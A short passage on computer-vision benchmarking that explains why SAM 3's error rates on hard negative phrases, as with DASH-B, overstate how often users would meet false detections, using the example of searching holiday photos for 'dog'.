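As with DASH-B, error rates on SAM 3's hard negatives don't show how often users will see a false detection. Somebody sorting holiday photographs might type "dog" and run SAM 3 on thousands of pictures of beaches and buildings. Its false detection rate on these would probably be much lower than on the benchmark's absent phrases.
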